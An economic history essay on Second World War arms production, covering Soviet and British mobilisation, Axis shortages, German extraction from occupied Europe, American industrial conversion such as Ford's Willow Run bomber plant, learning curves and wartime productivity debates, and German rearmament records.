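Large, poor countries had usually collapsed under massive attack. China (outside Manchuria) produced about 1.4 times as much as the Japanese empire in 1938, but its output per head was only $778, and its economy broke down after Japan invaded. Soviet output per head was also low, at $2,150, less than Japan's and about two fifths of Germany's. Yet the Soviet Union raised the military share of its output from 17 to 61 per cent between 1940 and 1942, a shift of 44 percentage points. The largest two-year shift was 38 points in Britain, 32 in the United States, 29 in Germany and 15 in Italy. Japan's was 43, but only between 1942 and 1944, when it was already losing.

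The war's share of Soviet GDP rose partly because the economy shrank. Soviet GDP fell from $417 billion in 1940 to $274 billion in 1942, while the resources going to the war rose from about $71 billion to $167 billion. If GDP had stayed at its 1940 level, the same war effort would have taken 40 per cent of it. Everything else the economy produced fell by more than two thirds, from roughly $346 billion to $107 billion. But the government had fewer people to feed, because the Germans had overrun territory where about 85 million people had lived in 1939.

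The Soviet government had prepared for this kind of war for more than a decade. In 1928 a military intelligence report predicted that the next war would need thousands of tanks and aircraft. According to *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020, edited by Broadberry and Harrison), Russia had 230 defence research and production facilities in 1917, and the number doubled by 1928, again by 1935, and again by 1940. In 1939 Soviet factories built 2,986 tanks to Germany's 2,100, and 7,480 combat aircraft to Germany's 8,295. The early start had a drawback, because many of the Soviet aircraft were out of date by 1941. Civilian factories had also made weapon parts before the war, which helped them switch to arms production after the invasion.

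The state had also forced peasants onto collective farms, which let it take their grain without offering them anything to buy. Food therefore still reached soldiers and war workers, whereas in the First World War Russian peasants had been able to keep it. But collectivization left Soviet farming unproductive, and many villagers hated the regime.

After Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet government moved arms factories out of the invaders' path. Local people carried out much of the evacuation without waiting for permission from Moscow. Stalin gave senior colleagues sweeping powers over the most urgent tasks, with Molotov in charge of tanks, Malenkov of aircraft, Beria of guns and ammunition, and Kaganovich of the railways. Harrison credits the evacuation with saving the specialised plants on which the rest of the mobilisation depended.

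But nobody was coordinating the whole economy. By the end of 1941 arms output had multiplied, but steel, coal, electricity, transport, and food and housing for workers were running short. Some relocated factories could not run because they lacked labour or materials. Near the front, the army and the militia took skilled men from the arms plants. Harrison doubts that the country could have kept up its 1942 effort for more than a year. By the end of 1942 the government had limited military recruitment and set up an Operations Bureau to decide between competing demands.

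Soviet factories concentrated on a few simple weapons for fighting on land. In 1942 they built 230,000 mortars, while Germany built 9,800. A mortar has a shorter range than a howitzer but needs far less metal. A Soviet 120-millimetre mortar weighed 280 kilograms, and a 122-millimetre howitzer weighed 2,400. Output of submachine guns rose from 90,000 in the second half of 1941 to 1.5 million in 1942. Soviet designers, like German ones, also adapted existing tanks. They mounted a 122-millimetre howitzer on the T-34, the main medium tank, to get a heavier weapon without developing a new vehicle. The best Soviet tanks of 1941, including the T-34, were better than the German ones, and Germany did not catch up until 1943.

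Allied aid made it easier for the Soviet Union to specialise in this way. Net imports, mostly American aid under the Lend-Lease programme, were worth 9 per cent of Soviet national income in 1942 and 18 per cent in 1943. Imports provided up to a fifth of new tanks in 1942 and up to a quarter of new aircraft in late 1943, the peak for each. American trucks, tractors and tinned food later helped the Red Army keep up with the retreating Germans.

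Most of the aid arrived too late to explain why the Soviet Union survived 1941 and 1942, but it helped the economy recover afterwards. In Harrison's 1988 figures, which use a narrower measure of income than the table above, the share of Soviet national income going to the war hardly changed between 1942 and 1943, but the part that the Soviet economy had to supply itself fell from 66 to 58 per cent of national income.

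### Why didn't Britain run out of food?

Before the war, Britain imported more than three quarters of its wheat and flour, butter, cheese and sugar. In 1942 it imported food at half the rate of the war's first nine months. But British farmers doubled their output of wheat and potatoes between the late 1930s and 1943, and average consumption fell only from about 3,000 to 2,800 calories a day.

The economist Mancur Olson explained this by substitution. He argued that only some uses of a good are essential, not the good itself. A rich country can lose a large part of its food supply and still feed everyone, because so much of its food normally provides variety and luxury. It can also move land, workers and money to where they are most needed.

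The historian David Edgerton, writing in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, goes further and treats British reliance on imports as a strength. Because Britain could buy food and oil abroad, it needed fewer people on the land than Germany did, which left more for the armed forces and arms factories. When ships became scarce, it saved cargo space by importing steel instead of iron ore, and meat and cheese instead of animal feed. Much of the Norwegian, Danish, Dutch and Greek merchant fleets joined the British side after Germany occupied those countries. Lend-Lease let Britain make fewer goods for export, and by 1944 it added more than 15 per cent to the country's own output.

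These advantages all depended on keeping the Atlantic open. The Allied and neutral countries lost 21.5 million tons of merchant shipping to enemy action, about three quarters of it to submarines, according to *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2024). They had started the war with just over 30 million tons. Convoys were the main protection. Doubling a convoy's length and width doubles the perimeter its escorts must guard but makes room for four times as many merchant ships. From 1943 American shipyards also built more than enough ships to replace the losses.

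The British blockade of Germany was less effective. The Royal Navy drove German merchant ships from the North Sea and the Atlantic, but it could not stop trade across the Baltic or over land. Britain therefore pressured neutral countries. Their ships needed a British certificate, called a navicert, to pass the blockade, and Britain blacklisted firms that dealt with the enemy. Even so, Sweden kept selling Germany iron ore for most of the war.

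Harrison and Voth suggest that the blockade may have had its greatest effect before it began. Fear of a blockade led Germany to spend heavily on domestic supplies of oil, rubber and iron ore, and to plan the conquest of farmland in the east.

### How did shortages limit Italy and Japan?

Italy had a higher income per head than the Soviet Union in 1938, but it never put more than 23 per cent of its output into the war. It depended on foreign coal and oil, and the war cut off most of its overseas trade. Germany was short of many of the same things, and the Axis powers shared much less with one another than the Allies did.

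Japan had more heavy industry than its tank output suggests. In 1942 it produced about as much steel as the Soviet Union, around 8 million tons, and mined 118 million tons of coal to the Soviet Union's 75 million. Yet from 1942 to 1944 it built 2,400 tanks, while the Soviet Union built 77,500. Phillips O'Brien, a historian of strategy, explains that Japan used its steel for warships and merchant ships, while the Soviet Union used its steel for tanks.

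Japan needed the merchant ships to import much of its raw material, including bauxite (the ore of aluminium) from the Dutch East Indies. When the Allies sank a loaded freighter, Japan lost the cargo and had to use more steel to replace the ship or manage with fewer ships. By 1944 it could not import enough bauxite and steel to build the aircraft it had planned. Its own steel output fell from 8.8 million tons in 1943 to 6.5 million in 1944.

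Japanese aircraft production still rose until the middle of 1944, from 306 airframes in January 1939 to 2,541 in May 1944. The economic historian Tetsuji Okazaki studied a Mitsubishi plant in Nagoya that had 86 outside suppliers in 1939 and 204 in 1944. This network made rapid growth possible, but it also made the plant more vulnerable to disruption. In December 1944 an earthquake and American bombing wrecked many of the suppliers around the city, and production collapsed.

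### Why did Germany get more from the occupied west?

Germany invaded the Soviet Union partly to get its grain and raw materials, but France supplied as much food as all the occupied Soviet territory, and more industrial materials. Germany extracted 30 to 40 per cent of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, and much less from most of the east.

The economic historian Hein Klemann estimates that Germany took 75.6 billion Reichsmarks in payments from occupied western Europe, or 1,170 per inhabitant, and 9.3 billion from the east, or 90 per inhabitant.

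Germany took thirteen times as much per person from the western countries as from the eastern ones. Income accounts for part of this gap. Before the war, output per head was about twice as high in the west ($4,593) as in the east ($2,161). If people needed $1,000 a head to live and work, the west had about three times as much left over per person. That is far less than thirteen times, so differences in income cannot be the main reason.

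German policy and the fighting did more to widen the gap. In the west, Germany mostly left factories running and bought their products with money taken from the occupied countries' treasuries and central banks. In the east, where the Nazis regarded the population as racially inferior, armies seized food and sent workers to Germany by force. They also fought back and forth over the same land and, when they retreated, destroyed what they could not carry. Seizing machines, stocks and workers gives an occupier an immediate gain but leaves less output to take later.

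Klemann's regional figures exaggerate the contrast because they leave out forced labour and unpaid plunder, which fell heavily on the east. When he includes both, he estimates that the occupied countries covered 28.6 per cent of Germany's war costs, although their combined economies had been about twice the size of Germany's.

Germany could have taken more even from occupied western Europe. It kept scarce coal and raw materials for itself, so French factories often could not fill German orders, and French GDP in 1944 was half what it had been in 1938. From 1942 the occupiers also rounded up young western Europeans to work in Germany, but two went into hiding for every one who was caught.

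### Did production win the war?

Goldsmith argued in 1946 that the Allies won through "their ability to produce more, and vastly more, munitions than the Axis". He left open what had saved them from defeat in the early years, so his argument is consistent with Harrison's division of the war into two phases.

Richard Overy's *Why the Allies Won* (1995) gives more weight to organisation and morale. In Broadberry and Harrison's collection, Overy points out that Germany had more steel, coal, aluminium and machine tools than Britain, yet Britain made more of almost every major class of weapon from 1939 to 1942. He blames badly coordinated German planning and an army that cared more about quality and frequent design changes than about quantity. Other historians of German industry put more weight on the time it takes to learn to make new weapons. Overy's account adds to Goldsmith's argument instead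 of replacing it, because good organisation was one of the ways the Allies came to produce more.

Morale mattered most in the first phase of the war. Germany and Japan counted on quick victories and did not expect Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States to resist so stubbornly. But millions of Soviet soldiers surrendered in 1941 and 1942, so the Soviet Union's survival does not by itself prove that morale was high. Overy also finds that German workers kept supporting the war under heavy bombing, so it is hard to explain the later Allied victories by a difference in the will to fight.

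O'Brien asks what happened to the weapons after governments ordered them. In July 1944 aircraft made up 48 per cent of German munitions output by value, and tanks and other armoured vehicles only 8 per cent. He argues from this that historians have paid too much attention to land battles. By his estimate, the German armour lost at Kursk in 1943, one of the largest tank battles of the war, came to about 0.2 per cent of a year's output. He must mean the output of all munitions, since 0.2 per cent of the tanks Germany built that year would be about twenty, far fewer than it lost in the battle.

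In O'Brien's account, Allied air and sea power kept Axis weapons out of battle in three ways. Attacks on ships and railways kept raw materials from the factories, so some weapons were never built. Bombing damaged the factories themselves, though less than its planners had hoped. Many finished aircraft also crashed or broke down on the way to the front, because fuel shortages had cut pilot training and rushed production had left faults. At times Japan lost twice as many aircraft outside combat as in it.

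The production figures give some support to O'Brien. In 1942 the Allies built 3.1 combat aircraft for every Axis one. By 1944 the ratio had fallen to 2.4 because German and Japanese output had grown so fast, yet both countries were losing the air war badly. Losses before battle and shortages of fuel and trained pilots explain this much better than the number of aircraft built, although that number counts an American heavy bomber and a German fighter as equal.

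But the cost of weapons is a poor guide to how much each front mattered. Infantry are cheap to equip, and an army that has lost its infantry cannot hold ground. From June 1941 to January 1944, the Soviet Union faced at least 90 per cent of Germany's front-line ground forces. O'Brien accepts that the Red Army killed more German soldiers than the western Allies did, but argues that the air and sea war made this possible by drawing German fighters away from the east. His argument is convincing for the period from the summer of 1943, when Germany was moving its fighters home, but the Soviets had won at Stalingrad several months earlier.

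## How does a civilian industry switch to making weapons, and how long does it take?

American factories made fewer than 3,000 military aircraft in 1939 and more than 96,000 in 1944. Firms that had never built a weapon did much of the work of arming the United States. They could reach full output within months if the weapon resembled their peacetime product, but could need years if it didn't. Ford took about three and a half years to get from its first look at a heavy bomber to its peak monthly output.

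### American orders before Pearl Harbor

In June 1938 Congress authorised "educational orders", small weapons orders that let a firm learn how to make a weapon and which machines it would need. In January 1939 President Roosevelt asked for $300 million for army aircraft. The British and French were soon ordering more aircraft than the American army, and American aircraft plants expanded with their money while the United States was still at peace.

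But these orders were small compared with what followed. By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States had spent less than 5 per cent of its military total for 1940–45, adjusted for inflation, according to Field (2018), *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*. Yet the economy was already close to full employment, as Ilzetzki (2023) points out in *Learning by Necessity*. Factories were busy with civilian goods, and car output in 1941 was approaching its 1929 record.

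The car industry used 18 per cent of the country's steel, 80 per cent of its rubber and 34 per cent of its lead in 1939. When the government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, it therefore freed materials as well as workers and buildings.

### What could the car makers reuse?

In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, proposed using spare capacity in car plants to build 500 fighter aircraft a day. Car executives replied that few of their machines could make aircraft parts. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but the technical problem was real. A lathe can make parts for a car or a gun, but many machines in car plants could make only one part, such as those that bored every cylinder of a particular engine block at once. The firms could reuse their foundries, forges, general-purpose machines and tool rooms, and their engineers knew how to plan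 an assembly line. They moved out much of the other equipment to make room for new machines.

Making the M-20 armoured car involved little that was new to a car firm. Ford began production in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month by September (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*). Four months was unusually fast even for a vehicle, because the M-20 was a turretless version of an armoured car that Ford was already building.

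Tanks and aircraft usually needed new plants. In August 1940 Chrysler agreed to run a government-funded tank factory outside Detroit, and it completed its first tank there in April 1941. Private firms were reluctant to pay for such plants because they expected the plants to stand idle after the war. *Historical Economics of Wars in the 20th Century* (Streb and Vonyó, 2014) notes that the British and German governments had to finance arms factories in the late 1930s for the same reason.

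The American government set up the Defense Plant Corporation in August 1940 to build factories and lease them to private companies. It also let firms that invested their own money deduct the cost from their taxable income over five years, much faster than usual. The government paid for about two thirds of the new manufacturing plant built during the war. The firms mainly supplied managers, engineers and their existing buildings.

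### Ford's Willow Run bomber plant

In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the San Diego factory of Consolidated Aircraft, which had designed the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined heavy bomber. He found a plane "put together as a tailor would cut and fit a suit of clothes". Ford proposed to build one every hour, and the established aircraft makers thought this was preposterous.

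Ford first had to adapt the bomber for assembly-line production. Consolidated's drawings left much to the judgement of experienced fitters, so Ford's draughtsmen had to redraw them. Sorensen's team then divided the plane into 11 major assemblies and those into 69 subassemblies, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. This let many more people work on a bomber at once than could fit inside a finished one.

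The museum's *Flow Chart for B-24 Production at the Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944* shows how workers assembled the bomber. They joined each fuselage to the centre of the wing and the landing gear, then sent it down one of four parallel lines, where they added the nose and tail. The four lines merged into two, where workers fitted engines and wingtips, and the two merged into one for finishing and fuelling. The parallel lines gave workers more time for the slow jobs. For the plant to produce a bomber every hour, the last line had to move every hour, but each of the first four had to move only once every four hours.

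Ford shaped many of the aluminium parts with hard steel dies, as it did car bodies. Aircraft firms used softer dies that wore out sooner but cost less to replace when a design changed. Ford's method was cheaper only if Ford could make thousands of identical parts.

Ford began building the plant in the spring of 1941, on farmland west of Detroit. Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*, a hobbyist's history, puts the plant's cost at $47 million and its floor space at 3.5 million square feet. The government bought the factory from Ford and leased it back. It also built a highway to the site and in 1943 spent $20 million on housing for the workers, because more than 40,000 people had to come to a place where few had lived. Most of them needed training, so Ford ran an apprentice school. Ford kept losing people it had trained because the armed forces drafted 8,200 of its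 workers, according to the blog World War 2 in Review (2025).

Ford relied on other companies for parts of the bomber. Buick, for example, built engines for it in a new government plant near Chicago. At first the government wanted Ford only to make parts and send them to Consolidated and to Douglas, another aircraft firm, for assembly. This worked badly, and by October 1941 Ford had permission to build complete bombers. It still sent out 1,893 kits during the war. Each contained about 80 per cent of the parts for a B-24 and filled two lorries, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

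Ford finished its first bomber in about October 1942, but output rose slowly, and by 1943 critics were calling the plant "Will it Run". The air force kept changing the design as crews reported problems from combat, and Ford had to alter dies and rearrange the line each time.

Across the aircraft industry, the government dealt with design changes by separating manufacture from modification. Factories built a standard model, and special centres then altered the finished aircraft to suit the army or navy. This kept the production line moving but duplicated some work, since a modification centre might remove equipment that a factory had just installed.

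| Date | Stage | Months since January 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1941 | Sorensen visits San Diego | 0 |
| October 1941 | Ford may build complete bombers | 9 |
| October 1942 | First complete bomber | 21 |
| December 1943 | 1,315 complete bombers so far | 35 |
| August 1944 | Peak of 428 complete bombers in a month | 43 |
| May 1945 | Production ends, with about 8,685 built, including kits | 52 |

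*Output to 1943 and peak from History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*; first bomber from Airplanes Online.*

These figures imply an average of 88 complete bombers a month up to the end of 1943 and about 320 a month after that. The plant did come close to Sorensen's promise. The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* gives a rate of one every 63 minutes by March 1944. That must mean working hours, since one every 63 minutes, day and night, would be about 700 a month, more than twice the later average. Ford later planned to build 650 a month, or one every 45 minutes, which implies about 490 working hours a month. At one every 63 minutes, the plant would build about 465 in that time. That is higher than the peak for complete bombers, and kits could explain the difference.

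Ford never carried out the plan for 650. In the autumn of 1944, when the plant was near its peak output, the government sharply cut its orders because the air force wanted the newer B-29, which other firms were building. The plant was designed around one bomber, and it had taken so long to reach full speed that demand for that bomber was already falling.

Consolidated improved quickly too, although it had not started with a car maker's methods. The labour needed to build a B-24 at its San Diego plant fell from 24,800 hours at the beginning of 1943 to 14,500 a year later. Its cost per aircraft fell from $304,391 in 1942 to $124,516 in 1944. Willow Run started slowly but eventually supplied the air force with large numbers of aircraft. At its peak, its monthly output by airframe weight was half that of the entire German aircraft industry at its own peak.

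### The feasibility dispute

A month after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt announced production targets of 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks for 1942, and 125,000 aircraft and 75,000 tanks for 1943. The armed services added everything else they would need to fight with these weapons, from ammunition to barracks, though nobody had checked whether the economy could make it all.

Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, economists at the War Production Board, which ran the industrial effort, checked whether the economy could produce what the military wanted. Kuznets, who had developed the American national income estimates in the 1930s, estimated how much the economy could produce, subtracted what civilians needed, and compared the remainder with the value of the military's plans. He also compared the plans with supplies of metal, machine tools and labour, because a country with enough money for a programme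 could still have too little copper for it. By late summer 1942 he had concluded that the services could not have what they wanted by the end of 1943.

Setting production targets too high could reduce the number of finished weapons. Suppose there is enough steel for 100 tanks a month and the army orders 150. If the makers split the steel equally among all 150, each tank gets two thirds of what it needs, and the army may receive none that month instead of 100.

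General Brehon Somervell, who ran the army's supply organisation, replied in September that Kuznets's report should "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". He particularly disliked a proposal for a board of economists, politicians and soldiers that would match strategy to production. But the civilians on the War Production Board backed the economists at two meetings in October, and Somervell gave way. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the 1943 programme from about $93 billion to about $80 billion.

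The United States made about 47,000 aircraft in 1942 (78 per cent of Roosevelt's target) and 85,000 in 1943 (68 per cent). The 1942 figure is better evidence for Nathan and Kuznets, because the services had already lowered their orders by 1943. Tank output also fell far short of the targets, which totalled 120,000 for the two years, although by 1943 the army no longer wanted that many.

The two economists had been too pessimistic in 1940. When Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft that May, Ilzetzki reports, they thought the United States lacked the capacity to make them. The country made almost twice that many in 1944 alone. Their 1942 estimates were more useful because they covered the next fifteen months, when few factories not yet built could contribute much. Ilzetzki finds a lag of about nine months between spending on an aircraft plant and using its floor space.

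### How the government rationed metal

At first the government tried to direct metal to the most urgent work by giving each order a priority rating. Suppliers had to fill higher-rated orders first. But a rating only gave an order a place in the queue, and officials gave out so many high ratings that even firms with the top one could not get metal. Firms responded by ordering early and hoarding. Bunk, a history website, quotes Field's description of "intermittently idled capacity resulting from shortages and hoarding of scarce material".

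The War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942 to allocate steel, copper and aluminium each quarter. Each contractor listed the metal that went into one unit of its product. The army, the navy and other purchasing agencies multiplied these amounts by the number of units they wanted and sent the totals to the board. The board compared the total claims with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed tonnage. An agency that received less than it had asked for had to cut its own programmes. Each agency then divided its metal among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their suppliers.

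Suppose the navy asks for 1,000 tons of copper for 100 ships and receives 800. It must choose between building 80 complete ships and taking copper from something else. Under the priority system, it could have ordered all 100, and the shipyards would have discovered that there was not enough copper.

The plan left other shortages to other controls, so a plant could have all its aluminium and still wait for bearings, valves or skilled workers. The plan fully replaced the earlier system only in July 1943, a few months before American munitions output peaked, so it can explain little of the growth up to then. It probably did help the country keep production high.

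### Should the government pay a firm's costs or a fixed price?

A cost-plus contract repays the firm's actual costs and adds a profit, while a fixed-price contract sets the price in advance. Suppose both sides expect a bomber to cost $100,000. The table shows the firm's profit under three kinds of contract if the cost turns out lower or higher.

| Actual cost | Fixed price of $105,000 | Cost plus a fee of $5,000 | Cost plus 5 per cent |
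|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $130,000 | –$25,000 | $5,000 | $6,500 |

A fixed price gives the firm a strong reason to save labour and materials. A fixed fee gives it none, and a percentage fee rewards waste, which is why Congress had banned percentage fees.

But nobody knows in advance what a new weapon will cost. A car firm that has never built a bomber will either refuse a fixed price or demand one high enough to cover the worst case. If costs then fall as workers gain experience, the firm makes an enormous profit. According to Streb and Vonyó, every government that bought weapons from private firms faced a trade-off, because fixed prices made production more efficient but cost-plus contracts limited excess profits and the expense of bargaining. One solution is to begin with cost-plus contracts and switch to fixed prices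 once costs become predictable. German aircraft firms made that switch in 1937, according to *“Armament miracle” during World War II?* (Scherner and Streb, 2017).

Most American aircraft contracts repaid the manufacturer's costs and added a fixed fee for each plane. By the end of the war the law limited the fee to 4 per cent, and the government renegotiated many contracts retroactively. Renegotiation weakens the incentive to cut costs even under a fixed-price contract, because a firm has less reason to save money it expects to hand back.

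American aircraft plants nevertheless became much more efficient. The fee may have helped, because a firm earned it on every aircraft it delivered. A plant that could not find more workers or space could collect more fees only by building more aircraft with what it had. The government also audited the plants and made them report their labour hours every month. Patriotism and the hope of future orders presumably mattered too, but it is hard to say how much.

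### The learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who later headed American aircraft production, proposed that the cost of building a particular aircraft falls by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. In terms of labour, the formula is:

**Hₙ = H₁ × n⁻ᵇ**

Here H₁ is the hours needed for the first unit, Hₙ is the hours needed for the nth, and b measures how fast the hours fall. If they fall by 20 per cent each time n doubles, then 2⁻ᵇ = 0.8, so b = 0.322.

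Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours.

| Unit | Hours | Share of first unit's hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100,000 | 100% |
| 2nd | 80,000 | 80% |
| 4th | 64,000 | 64% |
| 8th | 51,200 | 51% |
| 100th | 22,700 | 23% |
| 1,000th | 10,800 | 11% |
| 2,000th | 8,700 | 9% |

If each doubling of total output cuts the hours needed per aircraft by 20 per cent, the 1,000th aircraft needs about 11 per cent of the hours of the first, because going from 1 to 1,000 takes almost ten doublings and 0.8 to the tenth power is 0.107. Most of the saving comes early. After the 1,000th aircraft, the plant has to build another thousand to cut the hours per aircraft by a further 20 per cent. Even so, a workforce of constant size would build the second thousand in only about 60 per cent of the time it took to build the first thousand.

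On this curve, the San Diego plant would have had to multiply the total number of B-24s it had built by more than five for its hours to fall from 24,800 to 14,500 in a year. All American factories together multiplied their total for heavy bombers by only 4.4 in 1943, even including new plants such as Willow Run, and San Diego had been building B-24s since before the war. Either it learned faster than 20 per cent per doubling, or something besides its own experience made its workers more productive.

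### Does building more weapons make them cheaper?

The learning curve alone doesn't show whether large orders cause weapons costs to fall, because governments also give large orders to plants that are already efficient. Costs may also fall because firms install better machines while they gain experience, or because new methods spread from other industries.

Liberty ships are the classic example of wartime production speeding up. American yards built about 2,700 of these simple cargo ships to almost the same design. The first took 244 days, and later ones took about six weeks on average. Economists long attributed the gain to learning by workers and managers. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used records in the National Archives to add data on the yards' investment in plant and the quality of their ships. Allowing for investment changed his estimates of learning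 considerably. According to Lafond and colleagues, his result showed that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning, and that better-equipped yards explained most of the growth in output per worker. Some of the welded hulls cracked at sea, and Thompson found that part of the measured gain came from building lower-quality ships.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer tried to separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of general technical progress across a much wider range of weapons. The two are usually very hard to tell apart because, when a factory's output grows at a constant rate, the logarithm of the total it has built rises in almost a straight line over time. Wartime production rose very fast, levelled off and then fell, so this relationship did not hold. Battlefield needs also determined most of the demand, so cheaper weapons were not the main reason for larger orders.

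"Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down? World War II as a Natural Experiment" uses 152 monthly series on labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, changes in unit cost for more than 500 military products, and contract price indices for ten categories. It found that experience with a product and the passage of time each explained about half of the average fall in costs. The hours needed to build an M-20 armoured car, for instance, kept falling after monthly output had dropped well below its peak. But the effect of experience varied widely between products, and the paper's measure of experience includes anything that grows with cumulative output, such as research.

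Ilzetzki looked for the effect of demand inside aircraft plants, using manufacturers' monthly reports to the air force to follow 83 models in 61 plants. He wanted changes in orders that were unrelated to how efficient a particular plant was, so he divided aircraft into six broad types, including bombers, fighters and transports. He then predicted demand at each plant from the output of all other plants making the same type. When the military needed more bombers, orders rose at bomber plants generally, whether or not a given plant was well run.

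Ilzetzki found that total factor productivity, which is output relative to a weighted total of labour and capital, rose by about a third of a per cent within a year for each extra 1 per cent of demand. If that held for large changes, a plant whose orders doubled would need about 20 per cent less labour and capital per aircraft. This matches the textbook learning curve, but Ilzetzki's estimate concerns the current rate of production, while Wright's law concerns the total built so far. When he allowed for current production, the effect of accumulated experience faded quickly. The two quantities moved so closely together that he could not fully separate them, so he does not conclude that learning was unimportant.

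The gains were largest in plants that were already near capacity. After an increase in demand, labour productivity rose 60 per cent more in the plants that had used their equipment most intensively early in the war than in other plants, and total factor productivity rose twice as much. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with no slack cannot meet a larger order by running idle machines longer, so it must find a better method. The busiest plants sent more work to outside suppliers and did more to reduce absenteeism. Suggestive evidence indicates that they also adopted assembly lines faster.

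His method compares plants with one another in the same month, so it leaves out any improvement shared across the industry. Between January 1942 and the peak, the industry's labour and floor space each grew about two and a half times, while the number of aircraft produced grew about three and a half times, which implies that productivity rose by about 35 per cent. The rise was far larger when measured by weight, because the average aircraft was getting bigger.

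### Did mobilisation make American manufacturing less productive?

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945, or by almost a fifth over the four years. By 1948, when factories were back to making civilian goods, it was still about 9 per cent below its 1941 level.

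Field accepts that individual weapons became much cheaper to build. He attributes the overall decline mainly to the change in what factories made. American firms had decades of experience making cars and refrigerators, but in 1942 they had to switch to unfamiliar products. Japan's conquests in Asia also cut off most natural rubber, and German submarines reduced oil deliveries to the east coast.

Productivity can rise in every arms plant while falling in manufacturing overall. Suppose that 100 workers each make $10 worth of civilian goods an hour. The government moves 60 of them to aircraft production, where they each produce $5 an hour at first and $8 after two years. Productivity in the aircraft plant has risen by 60 per cent, but average hourly output across all 100 workers has gone from $10 to $7 and then to $8.80, still below where it started. Ilzetzki measured changes within arms plants,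 like the rise from $5 to $8, while Field measured changes across manufacturing, like the fall from $10.

The wartime part of Field's estimate is the less reliable, because it depends on how one values a bomber against a car. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), a reply to reviewers of his book, he concedes that such estimates are especially difficult when the mix of products changes drastically. He puts more weight on the comparison between 1941 and 1948, two years in which factories made mostly civilian goods. But his estimate of the decline between those years has also changed, from 0.35 per cent a year in 2011 to 0.55 per cent in his 2018 draft and 1.4 per cent in 2023. All three estimates show a loss, but they differ enough to leave its size in doubt.

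The economist Robert Gordon, by contrast, argued in 2016 that the war raised productivity permanently, because firms kept what they had learned and "people do not forget". Field replies that much of this knowledge was of little use in peacetime. For example, builders short of steel had learned to hold up factory roofs with specially dried timber, but had no reason to continue once steel was available. Most of the weapons went out of production in 1945, and later military hardware had shorter production runs and cost much more per unit.

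Field's argument is stronger for manufacturing as a whole, since Gordon's account implies that productivity had risen by 1948 and the data point to a fall. But some knowledge lasted. Ilzetzki found that aircraft plants with high wartime output took out more patents in the following decade if they had also been working close to capacity. We also cannot tell from comparing two dates what productivity would have been in 1948 without the war.

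Field also credits the 1930s with much of the capacity the government converted. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026), he calls the Depression years the most technologically progressive decade of the century and argues that they left the economy able to produce far more in 1941 than in 1929. If he is right, the United States owed its wartime output to prewar improvements as well as to anything its factories learned while making weapons.

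## What do Germany's records show about its armament from 1933 to 1945?

Prewar growth also mattered in Germany, which had been rearming since 1933. Historians who later studied the accounts of individual aircraft firms found that growth began well before Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942, and that it was steadier than his ministry's index suggests. On that index, arms output more than tripled by July 1944 despite Allied bombing, a rise that became famous as Speer's "armaments miracle".

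### Rearmament before 1939

The military took about 1 per cent of German output in 1933, 10 per cent in 1935 and 20 per cent in 1938. These figures come from *Hitler's American dream*, a Times Higher Education review of Adam Tooze's history of the Nazi economy, *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). In Tooze's view, no capitalist state had ever shifted so much of its output to the military in peacetime.

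The government paid for this largely with newly created credit. A quarter of German workers had been unemployed in 1932, so for several years the extra spending put idle people and factories to work without raising prices much. By 1936–37 unemployment was below 5 per cent. According to Gordon (2009), *Review of The Wages of Destruction*, more than 80 per cent of the increase in public spending went on rearmament, and relatively little on motorways and other public works. Because so much capacity had been idle, civilians could also consume more. Gordon cites estimates that consumption per head rose by about 23 per cent between 1933 and 1939, and criticises Tooze for giving the impression that it stagnated.

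Germany could not buy foreign ore, oil or rubber with domestic credit. It needed foreign currency, which it earned by exporting. Rearmament increased the need for imports, but factories busy with weapons had less room for the export orders that paid for them. The government responded with export subsidies and import controls. It could also have devalued the Reichsmark to make German goods cheaper abroad, as most of its neighbours did in 1936. Tooze argues that it didn't because a weaker currency would have made Germany's large foreign debts harder to service. Gordon finds this unconvincing, since Germany had suspended repayments in June 1934 and could have repudiated the debts altogether.

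Once almost everyone had a job, arms plants had to take workers from other employers. Farming employed 29 per cent of German workers in 1933, but small farms needed many workers to feed the country. Tooze points out in a later essay that in the 1940s more people still worked on German farms than served in the armed forces. Steel remained scarce during the war, and falling coal output in occupied France made the shortage worse.

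Germany was also short of fuel. When it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its petrol stocks were less than a third of what British planners considered the minimum for an army, and its forces took 700,000 horses with them. In 1942 Britain imported more than five times as much oil from the United States as Germany did from Romania, its only foreign source of petrol.

### Who counted German arms?

Speer's planning office calculated the armaments index every month. It valued most weapons at 1943 prices, measured aircraft by weight, and set the average of January and February 1942 at 100. The statistician Rolf Wagenführ published the figures in 1954, and *Anhang*, a statistical appendix, reprints them with separate series for tanks, aircraft, ammunition and other groups.

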